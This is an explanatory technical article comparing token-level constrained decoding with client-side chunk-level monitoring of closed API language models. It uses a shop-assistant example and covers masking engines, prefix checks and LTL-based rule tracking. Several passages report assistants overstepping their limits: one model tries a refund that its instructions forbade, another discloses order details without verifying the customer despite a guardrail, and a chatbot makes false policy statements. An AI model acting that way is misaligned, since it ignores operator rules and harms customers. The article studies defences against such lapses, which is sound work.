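# Token-level constrained decoding and chunk-level monitoring for language models reached only through an API

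## How a model behind an API writes text, and where that text can be checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most businesses that build on the strongest models reach them through an application programming interface (API). They send text to the company that runs the model and get text back, but never have a copy of the model itself. A model available only this way is called a closed model.

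A business usually wants a model's output to follow rules, such as using a fixed data format or not giving out personal details, and there are two broad ways to enforce them. Token-level constrained decoding sets the probability of every rule-breaking continuation to zero before the model's next token, a small piece of text, is chosen. In chunk-level monitoring, the model writes freely and a program run by the business reads each finished chunk, then accepts it, rejects it or stops the output. Constrained decoding has to run inside the system that generates the text, which the business doesn't own if the model is closed, while monitoring needs only the text itself.

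An online shop's customer-service assistant, for example, can look up orders and file refunds. The shop imposes two rules. Every refund request must be in JSON, a text format of named fields inside braces that other software can read, and the assistant must not look up an order before confirming who the customer is.

The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test that simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The model talks to a simulated customer and acts through tools, which are functions that the shop's software runs when the model writes a request for them (a tool call). The retail policy in the follow-up benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the model to first establish the customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code, and to get an explicit yes before it changes anything in the database.

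### The generation loop

The model produces tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce, and in a real model that list has tens of thousands of entries or more. To write one token, the model processes everything so far, meaning the prompt plus its own output up to that point, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

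$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so a token whose logit is one point above another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose the shop's assistant has a vocabulary of only four tokens and has written `{"order_id": "#W2890441", "amount":` so far in a refund request.

| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Probability under a JSON rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `about` | 3 | 20.09 | 64.4% | 0 |
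| `5` | 2 | 7.39 | 23.7% | 73.1% |
| `"` | 1 | 2.72 | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| `}` | 0 | 1.00 | 3.2% | 0 |

The software running the model then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Nearly two draws in three give `about`, which makes the output invalid because JSON does not allow that bare word after the colon. Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, but it helps little here. A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of `about` to 86%, and a temperature of 2 only lowers it to 46%.

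The last column shows constrained decoding at work. After that colon JSON permits a digit or a quotation mark, so the software sets the other two logits to minus infinity, softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero, and the survivors share the whole in their old proportion. The list of permitted tokens at a given step is the mask. There is nothing exotic about the operation. Ordinary top-k sampling, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets out, also assigns minus infinity to every logit outside the k highest. What it takes is access to the logits at every step. (The quotation mark survives here because a string is legal JSON. If the shop insists on a number, it needs a stricter rule, and a stricter mask.)

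The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text to get new logits. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this loop, which repeats until the model produces a special stop token or the output reaches a maximum length. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 draws, each conditioned on all the earlier ones, so a bad early token affects everything after it.

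### What crosses the network

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes three parties: Anthropic itself, "operators", who reach the model through the API, typically to build products, and "users", who talk to the result. In the example, these are the provider, the shop's developer and the customer. The developer's program is the client in the networking sense, because it calls the API. One person can be both developer and user, as when someone builds an app for private use. Anthropic also notes that operators are often not following the conversation as it happens, so any check has to be a program.

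The shop's program passes the customer's messages to the provider and the replies back to the customer, so the shop can withhold text before the customer sees it. The shop has no comparable control over what happens at the provider's end.

A typical request contains the model's name, the conversation so far, a limit on output tokens and descriptions of any tools. According to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, the company's API by default generates the whole output before sending it in one response. The client can instead ask for a stream, which delivers text while the model is still writing. According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, such a stream contains fragments of text, fragments of JSON for tool calls, the reason the output stopped, and token counts. In one sample exchange, the client asks about the weather in San Francisco, using 472 input tokens. The 89-token reply starts with "Okay",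 a comma, " let" and "'s" as separate events and ends with a call to a weather function.

None of these events includes the logits, which stay on the provider's servers along with the model's weights, the softmax and the draw. Some APIs will return the log probabilities of a few top tokens, but Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that commercial providers do not expose the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The researchers therefore built two versions of their enforcement system, a fine-grained one for models with public weights and a coarser one for closed models.

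The provider also decides how to split the text into fragments, which may not line up with tokens or words. One of Anthropic's sample fragments is "ello frien", and another is nine words long. For tool calls, the company's current models emit one complete field and its value at a time, so the client sees a pause and then a burst of text. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, but the client may receive only a summary of it or nothing at all, in which case a monitor on the client's side cannot check the full reasoning.

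### Three places to enforce a rule

A rule can take effect inside the generation loop, on the stream as it reaches the client, or on the finished answer.

Inside the generation loop, enforcement happens before each token is sampled, so a token that breaks the format is never generated. Cruz (2026), in *ATLAS-RTC*, put a controller at this point in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. The controller adjusts the logits before each token and can back up by a few tokens when the output drifts from the required format. Cruz objects that checks run after generation catch a malformed tool call only once it has used time and money, and that users must then usually pay for another attempt. But only whoever runs the model can intervene before sampling. For a closed model, that is the provider. The closest a client can get is a feature usually called structured outputs, in which the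 client sends a description of the format it wants and the provider does the constrained decoding on its own servers.

A monitor on the stream reads text that the server has already sampled, in chunks that might be sentences, runs of a fixed number of tokens or whole tool calls. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, treat the model as a black box known only by its inputs and outputs, and suggest the sentence as a natural unit of output. The model can still write a bad sentence, and the shop pays for it, but the customer need never see it if the shop's program releases each chunk only after checking it. Fragments are harder to judge than whole answers, and OpenAI warns developers that this makes streamed output more difficult to moderate. OpenAI's own moderation scores arrive only once the full output is available.

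A check on the finished answer can use the full text, but it runs only after the model has finished writing. Formal verification of model-written code is mostly done at this stage. According to *AGDecode* (2026), such methods typically need the complete output and often several rounds of generation with feedback from the verifier.

A tool call can be checked after it is complete and still be stopped in time, because it is only text until the shop's program runs the function. A check placed between the completed call and its execution therefore prevents a forbidden lookup in the order database altogether. This does not hold for tools that the provider runs itself. In Anthropic's web-search example, the query and the search results come back in the same stream, and the client never gets to approve the search.

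### Rules on form, content and order

The shop's JSON rule concerns form, meaning how symbols are arranged. A program can check the rule from the text alone, so it suits constrained decoding. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantee to what the decoder can emit, and does not guarantee that the resulting program is correct or ever finishes.

A refund request can be valid JSON and still send the money to the wrong account. Kamath and colleagues had a simulated customer demand a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, tried to issue the refund even though its instructions forbade it. A check has to compare the request with the shop's records to catch this error.

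Content rules concern what the text conveys. The standard example is "no personal data", which covers several different cases. A simple pattern can find a social security number by its format, but no pattern can determine whether a street address belongs to this customer or another one.

A rule about the order of events can be broken without any single piece of text looking wrong. Alamdari and colleagues give the example "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." Kamath and colleagues describe an assistant with a function that retrieves a customer's social security number. The call is a leak unless the customer has logged in, but its text is the same either way. They also report a run in which a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The assistant looked up the order and disclosed the details without checking the customer's identity,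 while a separate guardrail model was supervising it.

A check for such rules must keep a history. It needs a labelling function, the part that decides which facts hold at each step (for example "identity confirmed" or "order looked up"), and a precise statement of the permitted sequences. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for those statements. The shop's rule becomes

$$\textit{confirmed} \;\mathsf{R}\; \neg\textit{lookup}$$

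where R stands for "release": there must be no lookup up to and including the step at which confirmation happens, and if confirmation never happens there must be no lookup at all. The more familiar operator "until" would be a mistake here. It would also require that confirmation eventually take place, so a customer who only asked about opening hours would put the assistant in breach.

Checking the end result cannot replace checking the steps that led to it. Yao and colleagues score an assistant by comparing the final database with the correct one and by looking for the required information in its replies. They acknowledge that an assistant could pass even if it filed a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

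How soon a monitor can reach a verdict depends on the rule. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four states, based on whether the sequence so far satisfies the rule and whether any continuation could change that. The shop's lookup rule is currently satisfied at the start, because the assistant hasn't broken it but still could. Once the assistant has confirmed the customer's identity, the rule is permanently satisfied and the monitor can stop tracking it. If the assistant does a lookup first, the rule is permanently violated, even if it checks the customer's identity later.

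Now suppose the shop adds a rule that the assistant must eventually confirm the refund to the customer. This rule is currently violated from the first word until the confirmation appears, whether that takes ten words or ten messages. The violation becomes final only if the conversation ends without a confirmation, so a monitor that raised an alarm earlier would penalize the assistant for not having finished. On the coarser scale that Alamdari and colleagues use (satisfied, violated, or neither yet), an unfinished output can likewise satisfy an "eventually" rule but never violate it.

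The JSON rule behaves in both ways. No continuation can turn the prefix `{"amount": about` into valid JSON. The prefix `{"amount": 54` is not valid JSON either, but a closing brace would make it valid. If the answer reaches the output length limit at that point, the shop receives a broken request even though every token was legal.

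## Constraining every token by changing the softmax

The software builds a mask like the one in the refund example by working out which tokens are legal next. It has to do this at every step because the set of legal tokens changes as the text grows.

A mask usually enforces a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building larger pieces of text from smaller ones. In JSON's grammar, an object consists of an opening brace, a list of names with their values, and a closing brace, and a value may itself be an object. A schema, such as the shop's list of required fields for a refund, narrows the grammar. Because objects can nest to any depth, the parser, the program that checks text against the grammar, keeps a stack. It adds an entry when an object opens and removes that entry when the object closes. Formats without unlimited nesting need only a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with transitions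 between them.

### One step of the loop

To produce one token, the software does the following.

1. It takes the parser's state for the text so far.
2. It tests each token in the vocabulary. If the model appended this token, could some continuation still make the whole text legal?
3. It records the answers in the mask, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. It applies the mask to the logits and runs the softmax.
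5. It draws a token.
6. It feeds that token to the parser, which moves to its next state.

The stop token goes through the same test and passes only when the text is already complete. In a formula, if $p$ is the model's own probability and $q$ the probability after masking,

$$q(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) \times \text{allowed}(\text{token}, \text{prefix})}{Z}$$

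where "allowed" is the mask's 1 or 0 and $Z$ is the total probability that the model had put on allowed tokens. In the refund example the digit had 23.7% and the quotation mark 8.7%, so $Z$ was 0.324, and dividing 0.237 by 0.324 gives the 73.1% in the last column of that table. If $Z$ is 1, the mask has changed nothing. A small $Z$ means that the model was heading somewhere else. (Because $Z$ differs from step to step, masking also shifts the relative probabilities of whole answers, which can affect their quality.)

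Now suppose the shop's schema requires the amount to be the last field and a whole number. Suppose also that the toy vocabulary has a stop token, whose probability is negligible at first. The model's probabilities in the first row below come from the earlier example, and those in later rows are made up.

| Text after `"amount":` | Model's probabilities | Allowed | Z | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
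| nothing yet | `about` 64.4%, `5` 23.7%, `"` 8.7%, `}` 3.2% | `5` | 0.237 | `5` (certain) |
| `5` | `}` 50%, `5` 30%, `about` 15%, `"` 5% | `5`, `}` | 0.80 | `5` (37.5%) |
| `55` | `}` 90%, `5` 4%, `"` 4%, stop 2% | `5`, `}` | 0.94 | `}` (95.7%) |
| `55}` | stop 70%, `about` 30% | stop | 0.70 | stop (certain) |

The closing brace empties the parser's stack, so the mask then allows only the stop token. Without the mask, the model would have added a remark about the refund 30% of the time, and the shop's software could not have read the output.

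*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that the procedure works with any way of choosing tokens, provided the software has the probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step. With a closed model, only the provider has these probabilities.

### When a prefix check is correct

Step 2 does the real work. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, define what it means to get this step right. Let $\Phi$ be the rule, which is true or false of a finished text. A prefix $\omega$ is completable if some continuation $\omega'$ makes $\Phi(\omega\omega')$ true. A prefix check is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix:

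$$\text{sound: } \text{check}(\omega) \Rightarrow \exists \omega'.\,\Phi(\omega\omega') \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } \exists \omega'.\,\Phi(\omega\omega') \Rightarrow \text{check}(\omega)$$

(They call such a check a monitor, but it runs inside the generation loop and has nothing to do with a chunk-level monitor on the client's side.)

A check that only counted braces would be unsound, because it would let the model write `{"amount": about`, which no further text can make valid. A check that refused decimal points would be incomplete, and the assistant could never refund $54.99. Unsoundness is less dangerous than incompleteness if the software also tests the finished text, as the algorithm in *ChopChop* does. The model may then reach a dead end, but it cannot return an illegal answer. Incompleteness removes valid answers without any warning. With a complete check and either of two common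 sampling methods (top-k and top-p), every valid answer the model could give without the check is at least as probable with it. For context-free grammars, a check can be both sound and complete.

An ordinary parser or compiler can't serve as a prefix check. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, note that such tools check whether a text is valid as it stands. A JSON parser, for example, would reject the shop's refund request at every point before its closing brace.

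Real engines also have bugs. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five masking engines, including its own, on existing Java, Go and SQL code and JSON documents to check whether the masks allowed valid text. Most engines handled more than 99% of the samples correctly. But Formatron accepted only about 67% of the SQL samples, because it blocked queries that renamed a column, and LLGuidance stopped with an error on the Go grammar. A developer using Formatron for SQL would still have got grammatical queries, with no warning that the engine was blocking a common construction.

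### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A parser reads text in units called terminals, such as a number, a string or a brace. A model's tokens are runs of characters whose boundaries don't match those of the terminals. Park et al. (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this mismatch a key challenge in building a masking engine.

The order number `"#W2890441"` is one terminal, but a model will probably write it as several tokens, so the parser has to handle stopping partway through a terminal. A token can also cross from one terminal into the next. For example, a vocabulary may contain `"}` as a single token, which ends a string and closes an object. A `5` may be the whole amount or just its first digit, so the parser has to keep both readings open until the next character arrives.

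Whether a token is legal can also depend on text from much earlier. The token `}}`, which closes two objects, is illegal at the end of the shop's refund request because only one object is open. It would be legal if the same request sat inside a larger object. The parser's immediate position is the same in both cases, but in the second its stack also holds the outer object.

The straightforward solution is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, 152,000 in Qwen2.5 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. A 300-token answer from Llama 3 would need more than 38 million parser runs.

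### How engines make masks cheap

Engines avoid most of this work by preparing in advance, and Li and colleagues describe several shortcuts. The beginning of a token is usually also a token, so an engine can arrange the vocabulary as a tree. Once it rejects `a` after the colon, it can skip `about` and everything else on that branch. Many tokens are also grammatically interchangeable. For example, `12` and `47` are both pieces of a number, so the engine only needs to run the parser once for both.

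XGrammar, a widely used open-source engine, goes further and sorts the vocabulary in advance for each parser position. Some tokens are context-independent. After the colon, for example, `5` is always legal and `about` never is, whatever objects are open. Others, such as `5}}`, are context-dependent because their legality depends on the rest of the stack. The engine stores whether each context-independent token is legal before generation starts, then runs the parser only on the context-dependent ones.

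But preparation takes time, and the engine has to repeat it for each new combination of grammar and vocabulary. According to Park et al., existing methods needed tens of minutes for common grammars, and their own was 17.71 times faster. The delay is harmless if the shop uses one refund format all year, but it matters for agents, which may use a different set of tools for each request and need a different schema for each tool. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a post by XGrammar's developers, presents a new version of the engine built for such cases. *XGrammar++* (2026) describes how an engine can change the rules partway through an output, when a particular tag appears, and reuse stored masks for parts that different grammars share. It reports compiling grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines.

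The work that remains during generation can run in parallel with the model. The graphics processor (GPU) computes the logits, the parser usually runs on the ordinary processor (CPU), and the mask isn't needed until the next token is sampled. NVIDIA's *Combining Guided Decoding and Speculative Decoding* explains how TensorRT-LLM, the company's software for running language models, uses this. The GPU starts computing the logits, and meanwhile the CPU advances the parser by the last token and builds the mask, which is applied to the logits just before sampling. As long as the mask is ready before the logits are, the constraint adds almost no delay.

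In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This complicates the timing, because the parser has to advance through every drafted token and then go back if the large model rejects any. Masking only the large model is enough to keep the output legal, but an unmasked small model wastes drafts on illegal tokens. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on extracting data into JSON, NVIDIA found that masking both models raised the average number of tokens per pass from 2.65 to 2.86.

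*Gram2Token*, a system presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), moves the masking itself to the GPU. It groups tokens that behave alike under a grammar and stores the decisions there as compact tables. During generation, it looks up both the legal tokens and the next state without using a parser. The gains should be largest for formats that are reused often, for long outputs and for servers that handle many requests at once.

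Li and colleagues instead asked which parser stacks permit a given token, and proved that a finite automaton can recognise them. Their method, parser stack classification (PSC), builds an automaton for each token in advance and merges them into one. At each step the merged automaton reads the stack once and produces a mask for the whole vocabulary, so the time taken no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary.

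Their measurements, published in August 2026, give the time to compute one mask on a single CPU thread with Llama 3's vocabulary.

| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 325 ms | 26 ms |
| GreatGramma | 21 ms | 21 ms | 8.6 ms |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 ms | 0.83 ms | 0.07 ms |
| PSC | 0.0024 ms | 0.0026 ms | 0.0023 ms |

With Gemma 3's vocabulary, which is twice as large, XGrammar's time for Java rose to 649 ms, while PSC's did not change.

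XGrammar's figures seem to conflict with the "near-zero overhead" that MLC advertises. Part of the explanation is that the table measures all the CPU's work, while users notice only the part that does not overlap with the GPU's work. CodeLlama-13B took 81 ms per token on the older GPUs that Nagy and colleagues used. A 26 ms mask would be ready within that time, but a 310 ms mask would not, and a small model on a fast chip may leave too little time even for the 26 ms. Traffic also matters, because a server can process many customers' requests in one GPU pass, yet each request needs its own mask. In the end-to-end tests by Li and colleagues, the gap between PSC and LLGuidance widened as the server batched more requests and narrowed as the model grew.

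PSC gets its speed by doing work in advance. Preparing one JSON schema for Llama 3 took 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory on average, and preparing SQL took 78 minutes and 255 GiB. That suits a provider that prepares a common language once and shares the result. LLGuidance is already fast enough for a shop that sends its own refund schema, because computing the masks takes 0.07 ms per token, or about 22 ms for a 300-token answer.

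### Rules that a grammar cannot express

Code is the clearest example of how far token-level constraints can go beyond form, because a program can be grammatical and still fail to compile. Mündler and colleagues found that only 6% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, a language for web software, were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes a string.

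In one of their examples, a half-written program reads `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` needs a string. CodeLlama 34B's next token would have led to an error. A grammar would not rule out that token, because the mistake depends on a declaration two lines earlier. Their prefix check tracks the type of every variable and searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one. Here it finds that `.toString()` turns the number into a string, so the program can still be completed, and the model then wrote `.toString()`.

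Such a check is too slow to run on a whole vocabulary, so the researchers draw a token first and check only that one. If it fails, they set its probability to zero, renormalise and draw again. The model does not have to run again, and the final choice has the same distribution as under a full mask, because the legal tokens keep their relative probabilities. With Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. When they used full masks instead, every task hit the five-minute time limit.

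Across six models with public weights, type constraints raised the median time per task by an average of 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, two standard collections of short programming problems. The researchers attribute part of this to their unoptimised Python code. Compilation errors fell by more than half, but the share of programs that worked rose by only about 3.5% in relative terms when the models wrote code from scratch. Because the checker covers only part of TypeScript, the researchers kept every unconstrained program that already compiled and regenerated only the failures under constraint. The results therefore measure the effect of checking the finished output and then retrying failures with constraints.

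*ChopChop* is more general. A developer supplies a grammar and pruners, which are functions that remove rule-breaking programs from the set of all programs that a prefix could become. If any programs remain, the prefix can be completed. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. The check forbids a plus sign next, because it would end the second number at 2, which is even. It allows another 2, because the text could still become `1+221`.

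Nagy and colleagues used this to help three small models write TypeScript that compiles. Over 72 tasks at five temperatures, 86% of the programs compiled with the type rules in force, 72% with no constraint, and 60% with only a grammar. The grammar lowered the rate because it was incomplete: it covered a small fragment of TypeScript and ruled out programs that would have compiled. The system by Mündler and colleagues, which supports more of the language, reached 96% on the same tasks.

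The type check in *ChopChop* is complete but not sound. It never forbids a correct program, but it sometimes lets the model reach a dead end. CodeLlama-7B once declared a value constant and later wrote code that had to change it. The type rules would block the change but not the declaration, and by then the model could not undo the declaration. In such conflicts, models tended to produce legal but useless filler, such as blank space and comments, or nested arithmetic that grew until the checker timed out. Mündler and colleagues made the opposite compromise by requiring type annotations that TypeScript treats as optional, which excludes some valid programs.

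The first token passed in 96.4% of cases on the TypeScript tasks, but each check was slow. *ChopChop* added between 49 and 564 ms per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. For CodeLlama-13B writing TypeScript, it added 107 to 173 ms to the usual 81 ms per token, so generation took two to three times as long.

Safety rules are harder still, because they depend on the values that variables can take when the program runs. *AGDecode* addressed three of them for C: no division by zero, no use of a pointer that may be null (point to nothing), and no reading of variables before they have a value. A line such as `*x = 16 / num;` is acceptable only if the earlier code rules out a null `x` and a zero `num`. To check this, the system translates the half-written program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy them.

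The researchers tested the method with CodeLlama-13B on 77 tasks and gave the solver five seconds per check. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of the checks timed out. Checks that rejected a prefix typically took one or two milliseconds, while checks that approved one took a median of 1.1 to 1.95 seconds, depending on temperature. At one or two seconds per token, a 300-token function would take five to ten minutes.

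Checking time depended on how much the last few characters left open, so long programs weren't necessarily slower to check than short ones. After `arr[i`, the solver has to consider every expression that begins with the letter i, including longer variable names and sums. Once the statement is finished, only one reading is left and the check is easy. *AGDecode* therefore accepted tokens provisionally when the solver ran out of time and relied on a later check to cover the whole text up to that point. If the later check failed, the prototype could not go back and replace the offending token. Its evidence that the constraints make programs safer also consists of individual cases. The timing result is more useful here. A finished statement is a chunk, so for rules this slow to check, token-level enforcement ends up checking at the same points as a chunk-level monitor would.

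### Legal text that is wrong or unfinished

A mask enforces only what the grammar or the checker describes. When Nagy and colleagues asked CodeLlama-7B to rewrite a short program with only a grammar constraining its output, it answered "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar accepted the English words as a series of function calls.

The same gap appears in test scores. Li and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B turn instructions into JSON and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The model's first answer was correct 55.6% of the time without constraints, 56.6% with a general JSON grammar and 68.7% with the specific schema, so nearly a third of the answers were wrong even with the schema. On database queries, the SQL grammar raised Gemma 3 270M from 0.4% correct to 1.4%. The researchers chose these very small models to make the masking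 overhead visible. A leading model would score far higher, but the mask would not help it any more with getting facts right.

A mask also doesn't stop the length limit from cutting off a legal prefix, as with the refund request that lacked its closing brace. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps opening braces until it reaches the limit. Each brace is legal because enough closing braces could always follow. The ordinary mask allows any prefix that can be completed at some length, even if completing it would take more tokens than remain. As far as Dang, Song and colleagues know, the open-source engines Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's API all mask in this way, so none guarantees a valid output within a given limit.

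Their remedy is a stricter mask. With a limit of $n$ tokens, it allows a token at step $t$ only if the text can still be completed in the remaining $n - t$ tokens. The software works backwards through the automaton, marking the states that can reach a final state in one step, two steps, and so on. During generation, it uses these marks to check the states that each candidate token would lead to. Both calculations are matrix operations, which a GPU performs for the whole vocabulary at once. The method works only for rules that a finite automaton can express, so it can enforce a fixed refund schema but not JSON with unlimited nesting.

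Suppose the refund request has reached `"amount": 5` and has room for one more token. An ordinary mask allows another digit, but the token limit would then cut the request off before its closing brace. The stricter mask allows only `}`, so the shop gets valid JSON. But if the model would otherwise have written 55, the customer gets a refund of $5 instead of $55.

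## Checking whole chunks of text on the client side

The shop cannot mask a closed model's tokens itself, so it has to check the text as it arrives to enforce rules such as the one on order lookups.

### The monitoring loop

The program buffers incoming fragments until they form a chunk. It labels the facts in the chunk and updates its record of what the rule still requires. If the chunk breaks the rule, the program discards it and tries something else. Otherwise it shows the chunk to the customer or, for a tool call, runs the function.

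```
context    = conversation so far
state      = the rule
rejections = 0

while the answer is unfinished:
    accepted = no
    repeat until accepted, at most M times:
        chunk     = next sentence, fixed-length run or tool call
        labels    = label(context, chunk)
        new_state = update(state, labels)
        if new_state is not "violated":
            release chunk
            context  = context + chunk
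            state    = new_state
            accepted = yes
        else:
            discard chunk
            rejections = rejections + 1
            if rejections = B: run fallback and exit
            get the next attempt in one of three ways:
                resample     same context, same model
                re-prompt    same context plus a note on the breach
                substitute   same context, another model
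    if not accepted: run fallback and exit

if state still requires something: report it

fallback: send a fixed message or hand over to a person
```

The program saves the new state only when it accepts the chunk. Otherwise, a lookup in a rejected chunk would leave the rule permanently violated, even though the shop never ran the function. After a rejection, the model has to continue from the accepted text, which not every closed API allows.

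Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same loop to mathematical reasoning in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* Three models solved contest problems step by step while a gate scored each step. If the score was too low, the model tried again from the unchanged prefix, with at most 8 attempts per step and 12 rejections per problem. Average accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, and token use rose by 21% to 40%. The gate is an add-on trained on the model's own weights, so a client of a closed model could copy only the loop, and the loop alone does little. When the researchers rejected steps at random, accuracy stayed at 54.5% for Qwen3-14B, fell from 25.1% to 20.9% for a distilled Llama 8B, and rose from 56.7% to 60.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

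When the attempts run out, this system keeps the best-scoring rejected step, and after the twelfth rejection it accepts everything. This is sensible in mathematics, where a doubtful step may still lead to the right answer. The shop can't do the same, because it would be allowing an unauthorised lookup.

How many attempts the loop needs depends on how often the model writes something acceptable. Uscidda, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *LATTS*, show that if the check accepts a share $a$ of the chunks the model would write at a given point, resampling takes $1/a$ attempts on average. With $a$ at 80%, that is 1.25 attempts, and eight failures in a row would happen about three times in a million. With $a$ at 5%, it is 20 attempts, and a limit of eight would run out 66% of the time. An accepted chunk has the probability

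$$q(\text{chunk}) = \frac{p(\text{chunk}) \times \text{accept}(\text{chunk})}{a}$$

where "accept" is 1 or 0. This is the masking formula with whole chunks in place of tokens. Two acceptable sentences therefore keep their relative probabilities, which token-by-token masking does not ensure. Re-prompting and substitution change the distribution itself, so the formula does not apply to them.

Uscidda and colleagues also compared four fallbacks on 500 mathematics problems, allowing 32 attempts per step: giving up with a default answer, taking the best rejected step, going back to redo the previous step, and starting over. Going back was more accurate and cheaper than starting over. The other two cost less but solved fewer problems. In a live conversation, though, the program can only redo text the customer has not seen. To allow this, the shop has to hold back an extra sentence or two, which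 makes the customer wait longer.

### Where to cut the text

A chunk that is a full sentence is easier to label because it usually makes a complete statement, but the program must not mistake the decimal point in "$54.99" for a full stop. Fixed-length chunks are easier to cut but can split the text the program is looking for. If a chunk ends partway through a social security number, a search pattern will match neither part. The number is 11 characters long with hyphens, so the program should hold back the last 10 characters of each chunk and check them again with the next one.

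Tool calls are the easiest to handle, because the stream marks where each one ends.

Chunk length also matters. When Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum step length for Qwen3-14B, accuracy was similar between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and lower outside that range. Short chunks require more decisions, and long ones delay the intervention. This trade-off probably applies to customer-service replies too, but the specific numbers do not, since those replies are far shorter than the steps tested.

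### Turning text into facts

Alamdari and colleagues worked out the loop in detail for rules about order, in a family of algorithms called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). They define a black-box model as a function $M$. At step $t$ it receives an input $i_t$ and returns an output that depends on the whole history:

$$o_t = M(i_1, o_1, \dots, i_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, i_t)$$

If each sentence counts as one output, only the first sentence of a reply follows a real input. For every later sentence, the input is empty and the model continues the reply.

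The labelling function often needs the earlier conversation as well as the latest sentence. "Yes, please go ahead" authorises a refund only if the assistant has just proposed one. The function can be a search pattern, a trained classifier, a unit test, a person or another language model. In one example rule from Alamdari and colleagues, the assistant must warmly greet the customer and provide its identification number before going on. A search pattern can find the number, but a person, classifier or language model has to judge whether the greeting is warm.

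When the shop's own software can check a fact, it should supply the label. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents, driven by a small Llama model. A monitor guards six operations, including destructive repairs and reports to outsiders. Ordinary application code checks whether a repair has approval, and the monitor never sees the model's notes. In separate runs, the repair was blocked because its approval was missing or out of date. The four runs demonstrate the design but are too few to measure its reliability. Similarly, the shop's software should set "identity confirmed" only when the name and zip code match a customer record, not because the assistant wrote that it verified the customer.

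The monitor can only enforce rules about facts that someone thought to label. In a 2024 case that Alamdari and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements. A monitor would have helped only if it had a label for statements that contradict the airline's policy and a way to recognise such statements.

### Updating the rule step by step

TRAC tracks a rule using LTL progression, which rewrites the rule's formula after each step to describe what the rest of the conversation must satisfy. The rule is permanently satisfied if the new formula is True and permanently violated if it is False. Any other formula means the rule has not been satisfied or violated yet.

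The main rewriting rules are short. Here $\Box$ means "always", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until":

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{prg}(p) &= \text{True if } p \text{ is among the current labels, otherwise False}\\
\mathrm{prg}(\neg\alpha) &= \neg\,\mathrm{prg}(\alpha)\\
\mathrm{prg}(\Box\alpha) &= \mathrm{prg}(\alpha) \wedge \Box\alpha\\
\mathrm{prg}(\Diamond\alpha) &= \mathrm{prg}(\alpha) \vee \Diamond\alpha\\
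\mathrm{prg}(\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta) &= \mathrm{prg}(\beta) \vee \big(\mathrm{prg}(\alpha) \wedge (\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Each temporal rule splits into a part about now and a part about later. For example, "always $\alpha$" becomes "$\alpha$ now, and always $\alpha$ from the next step on".

The shop's lookup rule was $\varphi = \textit{confirmed}\;\mathsf{R}\;\neg\textit{lookup}$. The release operator R is shorthand, and the same rule in terms of "until" is $\neg(\neg\textit{confirmed}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{lookup})$. Applying the rules above to it gives

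$$\mathrm{prg}(\varphi) = \neg\,\mathrm{prg}(\textit{lookup}) \wedge \big(\mathrm{prg}(\textit{confirmed}) \vee \varphi\big)$$

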